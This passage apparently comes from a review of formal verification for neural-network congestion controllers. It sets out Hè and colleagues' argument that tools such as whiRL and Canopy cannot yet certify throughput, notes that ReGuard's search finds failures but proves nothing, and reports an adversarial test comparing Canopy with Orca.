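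Hè and colleagues object that verification can't yet establish how much throughput a controller will achieve, which is what an operator most wants to know. They say a proof for Sage would have to model the neural network together with the Linux kernel's packet pacing, the timing of acknowledgements, the queue and a changing link over hundreds of round trips, which they call intractable in practice. whiRL could not verify even Sage's neural network alone, because it does not support networks with internal memory.

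They also criticise whiRL for relying on simplified models and Canopy for relying on constraints specific to congestion control. The second criticism matters less to an operator who needs only a congestion controller. The objection about throughput is much stronger, and none of Verily, whiRL and Canopy overcomes it. ReGuard avoids the modelling problem by running the real software, but its search can only find failures, not prove that none remain. A certificate can rule out one kind of wrong decision throughout a stated range.

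Chen and colleagues independently tested Canopy over whole connections, using the adversarial search described earlier. Canopy's lowest link use was slightly below Orca's, so certified training had not improved worst-case link use in that test.
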